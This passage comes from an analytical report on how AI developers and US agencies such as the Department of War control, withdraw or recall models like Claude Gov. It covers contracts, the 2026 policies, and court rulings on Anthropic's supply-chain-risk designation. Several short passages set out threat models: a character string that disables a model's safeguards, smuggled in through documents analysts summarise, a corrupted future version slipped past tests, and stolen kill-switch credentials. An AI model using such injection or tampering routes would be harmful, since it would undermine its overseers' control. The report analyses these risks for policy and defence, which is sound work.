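The isolation of these networks protects the government from sabotage as well as from a disagreement with the developer. Neither a spy who broke into Anthropic's computers nor an angry employee could use them to disable the Claude model that analysts depend on. To affect the classified copy, an attacker would have to corrupt a future version and get it past the department's tests, or find someone with access to the network.

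The same isolation makes it harder for the developer to help. If Anthropic discovered that a string of characters disables Claude Gov's safeguards, it would have to alert the department and explain the problem to people who can act on it. It could not check whether anyone had already used the string, because it cannot see the prompts or the risk scores.

The department could then stop the model, limit who uses it or block the string with a filter. Stopping the model immediately would take away a tool that analysts and commanders may need, but doing nothing would leave the flawed copy running while Anthropic trains a replacement and the evaluators test it.

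A closed network limits who can exploit such a flaw, since an outsider cannot type the string into the model. But an attacker could hide the string in a document that an analyst might later bring into the network and ask the model to summarise. The danger would be greater if the model could also change files or send messages.

A remote switch would let Anthropic stop the flawed model within minutes, but it would also give the company the power the department feared, and anyone who stole the credentials might be able to use the switch too. It would be safer to leave the switch with the department and agree in advance who acts on a developer's warning, and how quickly. The department could also keep a second approved model on the network, preferably from another developer, so that its users would still have a model if it stopped a faulty one.

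## What government contracts let the developer and the agency do

A US agency can usually end a contract for an AI model whenever it decides that doing so is in the government's interest. The developer normally has no matching right, and if it supplied the model through another company, it may have no contract with the agency at all. Government policy moved further in the agencies' favour during 2026. In January the Department of War told its officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and in June the president issued a memorandum intended to stop companies from disabling AI that national security agencies depend on. An agency could still promise to stop using a model when the developer warns that it is faulty, but neither policy calls for such a promise.

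### The chain from agency to developer

In February 2026 Anthropic was the only company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which it reached through a partnership with the data analytics company Palantir, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*. Such an arrangement can involve four parties. The agency buys a finished system from a prime contractor such as Palantir, which builds the model into its own software. A cloud company supplies the computers, and the developer supplies the model. Each party contracts with those it deals with directly, so the agency may never sign a document that contains the developer's terms.

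Anthropic seems to have been in that position. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Anthropic's usage policy as one to which the department's "platform partners agreed". In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If an analyst had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would therefore have had a contractual complaint against the contractor. The department would have breached its own contract with the contractor only if that contract repeated the restriction. Anthropic told the appeals court that the department had known about the limits and accepted them for more than a year, but that would not by itself show that the department had signed a contract containing them.

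Anthropic also had direct agreements with the government. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. A month later Anthropic announced a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. A direct agreement does not necessarily cover a copy that a contractor obtained separately. Ending the $200 million agreement, as the department later did, would not by itself have ended a contractor's licence.

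Anthropic might find a dangerous flaw in the model and ask the prime contractor to stop running it. The contractor has presumably promised the department a working system, so agreeing might breach that contract, while refusing might breach its contract with Anthropic. It would probably ask the department what to do, since the department is the customer and can end the prime contract. Anthropic could not easily take the matter further, because a subcontractor generally cannot bring a contract claim against the government. The request would bind everyone only if each contract in the chain had a matching clause, and the department would have to agree to the one in the prime contract.

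### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. An addendum for government customers relaxed the commercial rules, and by January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans remained throughout.

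Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. Its concern about surveillance was more about gaps in the law than about errors. In an email quoted by the California court, Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". By his argument, an agency could obey the law while doing something that lawmakers would probably have forbidden if they had anticipated AI.

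Pentagon officials worried that such limits could hamper them in a crisis. CBS News reported that they gave the example of an intercontinental missile launched at the United States. Michael warned that the military might come to rely on a model and then be "prevented from using it" in an emergency. That risk would be serious if the supplier could block a prompt, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the classified network. An officer who broke the policy would still have received an answer unless the model's training led it to refuse.

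The policy would also have done little to help Anthropic withdraw a faulty model. It restricts what users do, so a flaw in Claude would not put any user in breach. Even if a forbidden use gave Anthropic a reason to end its contract with the contractor, Anthropic would first have to learn of the use, and it could not see the department's prompts.

### The disputed telephone call and the offer to leave

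In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained in a declaration of 24 March 2026 that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. At that meeting, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role, and the California court found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any limit on military decisions beyond the usage policy. The two accounts may be closer than they look, because if Anthropic said it would consider exceptions when the department asked, an official could reasonably have heard a requirement to telephone for permission during an operation. But Michael was describing a conversation, and the months of emails and draft contract language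 that followed apparently contain no such demand.

Even on Michael's account, the contract would have required the call, but Claude would have worked without it. A commander might still reasonably hesitate to break a contract in the middle of an operation, or object to having to make that choice. The department therefore had a legitimate reason to reject such a term, even though the term would not have given Anthropic control of the model.

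Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department remove Claude from its systems if it preferred another supplier. In making the offer, he accepted that the department would decide whether and when to remove the model. Anthropic's assistance would also have been useful, since its engineers could help a contractor find where its software depended on Claude and test a replacement.

The government ended its relationship with Anthropic without letting the company choose the date. On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote the same day that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months. Whether the government could lawfully compel a company to keep supplying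 a model is a separate question from what the company's contracts required.

### "Any lawful use" and the 30-day target

The Department of War (2026) set out the policy behind this dispute in an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He directed the department's head of acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

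Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and the department normally decides what the law allows. A defence official told CBS News that legality was the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user. The clause also removes one possible reason for a developer to end a contract. A company that has agreed to any lawful use cannot object simply because its model was used in an autonomous weapon, as it could if it had forbidden such use. It has to show that the use was illegal, which would be very difficult if both the prompts and the operation were secret.

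A contract could allow any lawful use of a model without guaranteeing that the model will remain available. The developer could still retire a version, suspend it because of a defect or decline to renew the contract. Hegseth did not mention any of these in his instruction. The contracts that carry it out may cover them, since lawyers often negotiate continuity of supply together with terms of use.

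In the strategy, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the department could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This was to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The target does not oblige a developer to release anything, and it may not apply to a model offered only to selected customers. But a developer that routinely withheld its newest models from the department could expect to lose contracts.

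Faster installation would get a corrected version of a faulty model to users sooner. Hegseth also wanted systems built from interchangeable parts, so that another company could connect a replacement without the prime contractor's help. An agency could then switch to a competitor's model while the original developer worked on a repair. But the strategy sets no deadline for removing an old model, so a classified network could have the new version within a month and still be running the faulty one.

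The same speed could weaken the tests the department uses to catch hidden faults. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and set up a board to meet monthly, with power to waive requirements not found in statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not behave as its makers intended. Two months later the department argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future model. If the department believed this, it had good reason to test for longer.

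### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. It directs them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block the use of an AI system their people depend on, "disable or degrade" it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

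It is unclear whether "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies only to modifying a system or to the whole list. If it applies only to modifying, no company is allowed to have the ability to disable a system, even if the agency wants it to. If it applies to the whole list, an agency could approve an emergency switch operated by the developer. The narrower reading is probably more natural, because the phrase comes directly after "materially modify".

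The memorandum is aimed at a company's capabilities, so a contract that merely forbids the developer to use a remote switch might not be enough. The memorandum could also affect contractual rights. If a developer could end a licence on 30 days' notice and the agency had to stop using the model when it ended, the developer could "prevent use" without any technical means. Agencies that read the memorandum broadly would try to remove the right to terminate too.

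None of this obliges an agency to keep a dangerous model running. The memorandum requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and it leaves that action to the government. It also defines "AI incident response", but the public text never uses the term again, so it does not set out what an agency should do when a developer reports a flaw. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may cover this.

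As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This includes companies that work only as subcontractors, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by supplying its model through Palantir. Several contested withdrawals might count as a pattern, though a single withdrawal for a genuine defect is unlikely to. An agency that needs such a company can grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days.

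The memorandum binds officials rather than companies, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. To bind a developer, an agency has to put the policy into a contract, and every contractor between the agency and the developer has to pass it on.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

The Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts of $200 million each in 2025, the same amount as Anthropic's. The contracts did not immediately put their models on classified networks. In February 2026 an unnamed senior Pentagon official told CBS News that xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model in a classified setting and that other companies were close to doing so. The official's account is reasonable evidence that the xAI agreement existed, but it does not establish the terms.

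Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended Hegseth's meeting with Amodei on 24 February. She stated under oath that Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth was pressuring Anthropic and had a motive to exaggerate how easily its rivals had agreed, but his remark still shows that the department did not want any supplier to have a say in how it used a model.

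OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei sent his employees a memorandum the same day, which The Information later published and the government submitted to the California court. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, so the memorandum is poor evidence of what OpenAI's contract contains.

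A safety layer, usually software that screens a model's prompts and answers, could still matter for withdrawal, depending on who runs it. If OpenAI runs it, OpenAI can block a newly discovered attack without waiting for the department to test and approve another model. If the department runs it, OpenAI can only supply a better filter and recommend it. A layer that OpenAI controlled could also stop the model from answering at all, which agencies are supposed to prevent under the June memorandum.

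Where a model is deployed also affects how well its developer can oversee it. In a cloud region, the company's cleared engineers could maintain the filters and notice faults if the agency let them in. On a drone or a laptop in the field, the model might run for weeks without anyone from the company being able to reach it.

The table compares the arrangement for Claude Gov, the best-documented case, with what the two government policies favour. Any company seeking a classified contract has to negotiate in that context.

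| Issue | Claude Gov in early 2026 | What the 2026 policies favour |
|---|---|---|
| Control of safety systems | Anthropic could not see or operate the monitor | No company able to prevent use or disable a system |
| Place of deployment | Partners' platforms, including classified networks | Models at all classification levels, with computing power "from datacenters to the edge" |
| Role of company staff | Answering feedback during testing; later access only with the department's permission | Systems that other companies can connect to without the prime contractor |
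| Ending the arrangement | The department could end its contracts; Anthropic's rights against the prime contractor are unpublished | Agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly resist |

### How each side can end a contract

Federal procurement rules give an agency several ordinary ways to drop a supplier. Anthropic lists them in its brief to argue that the department did not need to designate it a supply-chain risk. The broadest is termination for convenience, which lets the agency end a contract when it determines that this is "in the Government's interest", even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The agency normally pays for the work done but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. If the contractor has breached the contract, the agency can terminate for cause instead.

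A stop-work order is quicker and less final, because it halts the work while the agency decides what to do. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, issued such orders to Anthropic after the president's announcement. An agency may also negotiate a change to the prime contract that removes one subcontractor. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". A prime contractor such as Palantir could lose Claude this way but keep the rest of its work.

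These tools deal with contracts and paid work. A model on an agency's own machine doesn't stop running when the contract ends, so someone still has to remove it. On 5 March the department's chief information officer issued separate instructions to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. An agency could also stop using a model for safety reasons without ending the contract.

A developer with a direct federal contract has far fewer options. The standard terms allow the agency, but not the contractor, to terminate for convenience. They also generally require the contractor to keep working during a dispute with the agency. If OpenAI believed that an agency was misusing a model and refused to continue, the agency could treat the refusal as a breach and terminate for cause. OpenAI might eventually prove that the agency had broken the contract first, but it could also lose that argument.

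The developer can bargain for better terms, such as a right to suspend a model with a severe defect. It can also decline to renew the contract when it expires, or refuse to supply the next model. It may have more room to negotiate on some of the Pentagon's AI work, because the department can use "other transactions", agreements to which most procurement rules do not apply. The usual termination clauses apply to those agreements only if the parties include them.

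A developer that works as a subcontractor may find it easier to leave, because its contract is with another private company and can contain ordinary commercial terms. Anthropic's standard terms for Bedrock, for example, let it end a customer's contract with 30 days' notice. If its contract with a defence contractor had a similar clause, Anthropic could lawfully stop supplying that contractor, but it would have no contractual way to make the department turn off the copy already in use. The contractor might also refuse such a clause, since it would be responsible to the department for the missing model.

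### GSA's draft AI clause

The Pentagon's policies do not cover most civilian agencies, many of which buy software through GSA. In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence, for the duration of the contract, to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms.

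The draft made the licence irrevocable but still left considerable room for withdrawal. The licence lasted only as long as the contract. It allowed the government to use the system through "agreed-upon methods", which could mean sending prompts to the developer's own servers, so the government would not necessarily have had a copy. The contractor granted the licence, and a contractor that was a reseller could not grant more rights than the developer had given it. The reseller would have needed a matching licence from the developer, or it would have faced a claim for breach if the developer cut it off.

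The draft also assumed that suppliers would change and discontinue models. Before doing so, the contractor had to use "reasonable effort" to give the government both the old and new versions for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. A contractor could argue that reasonable effort did not include keeping a dangerous model running for a month, but the clause had no explicit safety exception. The agency and contractor could have added one, because the draft let them revise the licence and the rules on model changes for an individual order.

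Usage policies would have had less protection, because the system could not have refused a task on the basis of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies." GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A supplier would presumably have had to turn off a filter that enforced its own policy, but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training.

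The draft required the supplier, at the end of a contract, to delete the government's data and any version of the model customised for the government, including all backups, and to certify that it had done so. The government would have owned those customised versions, though the supplier kept its rights in the base model. The draft did not require the government to delete anything. This would matter little for a model on the developer's servers, but the developer could not have used the clause to get back a fine-tuned copy on an agency's own hardware.

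Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that companies objected strongly, including to the breadth of the licence. GSA published a much-changed version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covers only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order, and only the model's commercially available features. The contractor does not have to disclose model weights. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* notes that GSA also dropped the ban on refusals based on a supplier's policies. Civilian agencies would therefore have to accept limits that the Department of War has told its own officials to reject.

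The revised clause would still restrict changes to a model by requiring at least 30 days' written notice of material changes, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026). The notice protects an agency whose software a change might break, but it could delay an emergency repair unless the final clause or the individual contract allows an exception.

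GSA's March draft made the prime contractor responsible for every company in the AI system's supply chain. The June version divides those companies into four roles: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role has its own clause, which the prime contractor must pass on. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would apply to companies that "may not be party to the prime contract".

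Passing on these clauses would help the agency more than the developer. The agency could be more confident that a developer further down the supply chain had accepted its rules, but the developer would gain no right to instruct the agency. Passing on the clauses would also work poorly for openly published models. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for the developers of such models. A contractor can download gpt-oss without dealing with OpenAI, so there may be no contract to attach the clause to.

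The June text is also a draft. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments by 3 August before deciding whether to adopt the clause through a formal rule, a quicker departure from its existing rules, or both. A developer that wants an agency to act on its safety warnings can ask for such a term in its next contract without waiting for that decision.

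## How US courts treated Anthropic's control over models used by the Pentagon

Two federal courts reached opposite results when they reviewed the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 27 August 2026 a judge in California struck down one designation, after finding that Anthropic could not access a deployed model and that the government had punished it for speaking out. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld another designation under a different law, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Nobody asked either court whether a developer may recall a model. But the D.C. ruling lets an agency exclude a supplier because of its influence over future versions of a model, which matters to any developer that wants to keep a right of recall.

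### The memorandum of 2 March

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated the following Monday. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the memorandum contains the government's entire rationale.

Michael wrote that Anthropic had the technical means to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and might do so if it felt that the department had crossed one of its "redlines", the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. He also claimed that by insisting on contractual limits stricter than the law, "Anthropic seeks to grant itself an operational veto".

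Michael said the risk rose during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, allegedly asked for a role in approving operations, talked to the press in an "increasingly hostile manner" and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identify this operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Much of Michael's list concerns Anthropic's attitude. Public criticism doesn't give a company the means to stop a model, although the department could argue that it made Anthropic more likely to use any means it had.

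Anthropic answered the technical claim with its sworn evidence that it has no access to a delivered copy of a model. It answered the charge of a veto by pointing out that its limits were only contract terms. Amodei had also said publicly on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

This reply does not address refusals. A model that learned during training to refuse a task will also refuse it on a closed network, with nobody from Anthropic involved. Even if the evidence about access were entirely true, Claude could still refuse to do something the department wanted. The D.C. Circuit later decided the case largely on this point.

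### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth relied on two laws on 3 March. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As quoted in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it covers acts by "any person", not only an adversary. It also lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, but adds extracting data and acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product's design, integrity or operation.

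Section 3252 let the department exclude Anthropic from contracts for national security systems. The department used the 2018 act to order the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems and to bar contractors from using them on department work. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in the California court and the 2018 act designation in the D.C. Circuit.

### The California ruling

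Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The words "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" describe covert attacks, but Anthropic had said openly what it would not permit. Congress passed the law because it feared that suppliers might insert malicious code into military systems, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin wrote that a supplier "does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or insisting on particular terms.

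The evidence about access mattered most to Lin's ruling on due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. She found that the department had acted on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". If the department had told Anthropic about its concerns beforehand, the company could easily have explained that it had no back door. The government later relied on the risk of a hidden fault in a future model. Lin replied that this risk could not have been urgent, because the department decides when to install a new model.

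She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. The president and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public statement and attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Their other actions did not suggest that they feared sabotage:

- On 24 February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.
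- On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic a hostile party, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.
- In April, according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin responded by citing one of the government's own filings, in which it said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was the real concern, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the terms.

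The procedure was also faulty. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and to explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth asserted that no such measures existed, but the record contains no discussion of any. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.

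Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her ruling therefore protects a developer from punishment but does not entitle it to keep a government customer.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military supplies during a war. At the 19 May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude that "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's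 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a phrase that Anthropic quotes in its later petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic had argued that the word should cover only hostile acts because it appears near "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority disagreed because "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent.

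Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it already controls how the product functions. RedState quotes Katsas as calling such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

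The text gives this reading some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a company can extract data without meaning any harm. But "otherwise" usually ties a general word to the specific ones before it. Every manufacturer also decides how its product works, so if that alone is manipulation, the definition covers almost every manufacturer. Any limit would then have to come from elsewhere in the act, which allows exclusion only if it is necessary to protect national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

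The majority applied those limits leniently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected under its terms of use to a potential military operation. The department argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle.

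Lin had seen similar evidence and found it unpersuasive. The refusals she considered came from a commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. But these facts matter less under the majority's test, because even an accidental refusal shows that Claude can decline work an agency wants done.

Anthropic's lack of access to the deployed model did not help it. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anthropic could not force a new version on the department, so the power that counted against it was its control over what it offers next.

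The 2018 act also requires notice and a chance to respond, which Anthropic did not get before the order took effect. The majority called the omission harmless because hearing from the company "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This follows from the rest of the opinion, since the Washington case rested on a practice Anthropic openly admits, training Claude to refuse certain tasks. A hearing could have been more useful in the California case, where Anthropic could have used it to correct a mistake about back doors.

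### Whether both rulings can be right

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 requires an adversary while the 2018 act covers any person. The two rulings are compatible on the definitions but much harder to reconcile on the facts.

| Issue | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Bad motive on the supplier's part | Required, and no evidence of one | Not required |
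| Access to a deployed copy | None, which undermined the government's case | Not needed |
| Missing procedures | Serious | Harmless |
| Why the department acted | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The findings in the row on the department's reasons are the hardest to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and the department relied on Michael's memorandum for both. The majority nevertheless found that the order under the 2018 act had no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The difference may be partly because Lin was also judging social media posts by the president and Hegseth, which contained insults and banned all commercial dealings between Anthropic and defence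 contractors. Still, it is hard to believe that Hegseth had wholly different motives for the two orders.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's summary, she read the 2018 act as requiring the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252, and so would have found that Hegseth had no authority under it. (The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but it appears to have omitted a "not".) Her reading answers the majority's central argument, because if "manipulate" requires malice, a company that openly trains a model to refuse tasks is not a supply-chain risk under either law. An agency that dislikes the refusals would have to buy from someone else under the ordinary rules.

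### Would a right of recall cost a developer government work?

Anthropic never claimed a right to recall Claude from the Pentagon, and it had a strong incentive in court to stress that it could not stop a copy of the model from running. The rulings therefore apply to recall only by analogy.

A developer that can recall a model can deny the government the use of it, and under the D.C. ruling its reasons are irrelevant. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but still ruled against it, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI even if it wanted a recall clause purely to protect soldiers from a faulty model. Anthropic also lost even though it had no access to the deployed copy. An agency would have more reason to fear a developer that could disable a model remotely, and the June 2026 presidential memorandum already directs national security agencies to make sure that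 no company can disable a system they depend on.

The department's worry about planning is also reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief on the government's side, but his point applies to a developer's right to recall a model even if the developer never uses it, because a commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know that it will remain available.

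However, Anthropic lost its place as a supplier over one contract term. The department contracted with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train their models to refuse some requests and can change the next version. In the California case, the department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Influence over future versions evidently leads to exclusion only when officials choose to act on it, and here they acted against a company that had publicly rejected their terms.

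A recall clause for defects is also easier for an agency to accept than a ban on certain uses. A ban obstructs officials who want to do something they consider lawful, whereas a recall would remove a model that may be failing them, and they might well agree to that. If the department controls the shutoff and promises only to act on a developer's warning, it is hard to see what the developer would be manipulating.

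The formal designation did not end all of Anthropic's government work. The D.C. ruling does not bar its products from the federal government as a whole, and agencies were discussing uses for Mythos within weeks of the designation. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government offered nothing to contradict this forecast, but Anthropic made it while seeking relief, and it covered all the measures together. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

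The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight because since 26 March her temporary order had blocked the measures challenged in her court. But the designation under the 2018 act stayed in force during those months, so it apparently did not cripple the company by itself.

A developer's risk of exclusion therefore depends on who controls the recall. While the D.C. ruling stands, a right to stop or replace a model against an agency's wishes gives the agency a plausible legal ground for excluding the developer, and officials who already distrust the developer may use it. A clause requiring the agency itself to investigate a warning and suspend a faulty model carries much less risk. Giving up recall would not remove the risk, because the developer would still train the next model.

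National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the act against other "domestic providers whose technology restrictions conflict with government operational requirements". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Both warnings concern what agencies might do, and the department has not publicly designated another American AI developer on this theory.

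### The litigation in November 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also objected to the lack of notice, said the decision conflicted with the court's earlier rulings on due process, and said the majority had ignored "straightforward evidence" in its finding on retaliation.

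Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed a full-court rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. That argument is surprising because the ruling could affect any company that restricts its software, but full-court rehearings are rare and the government had good reason to play the case down. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. A rehearing would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

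A Supreme Court petition would normally come later, because a party that has asked for a rehearing can wait for a ruling on that request before filing.

In April, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in the California case to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it has now done. National Law Review reported in October that there had been no further action in the California case since Lin's permanent injunction. The government generally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, so it may still have had time to appeal when that report was published.

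The two sides had evidently not settled the D.C. case by 18 November, when the government was still filing against Anthropic. They have reasons to settle, given the agencies' interest in Mythos. But a settlement could leave the majority's reading of "manipulate" in place for every other supplier.

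## Copies installed on a customer's own hardware

A developer may keep control over a model on a customer's own server, even though the customer owns the machine and controls the building. Google sells its Gemini models in two versions for such sites. The air-gapped version runs without any link to Google, and Google says it cannot shut the system down from outside. The connected version stops if it loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes. Google could therefore probably switch off a connected copy on a bank's premises without the bank's help, whereas Anthropic needs AWS to stop a copy on Bedrock.

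### Two versions of Gemini

Google Distributed Cloud, which brings Google's cloud software to customers' premises, has an air-gapped version and a connected version. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, explains that the air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies, while the connected version puts Google-managed software on the customer's own hardware. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and entered public preview on the connected version that September. In April 2026, Google still described its newest models for connected customers as previews.

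Customers of the connected version have physical custody of their copy but only part of the administrative control over it. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specify one exact configuration of a Dell server with eight Nvidia graphics processors. After the customer has bought and tested the server, a Google technician visits to install the software. The customer then maintains the machine, and Google Cloud manages the software on it. In the first preview, a customer that wanted to disable part of the service had to contact Google, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025).

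### How protected hardware hides weights from the machine's owner

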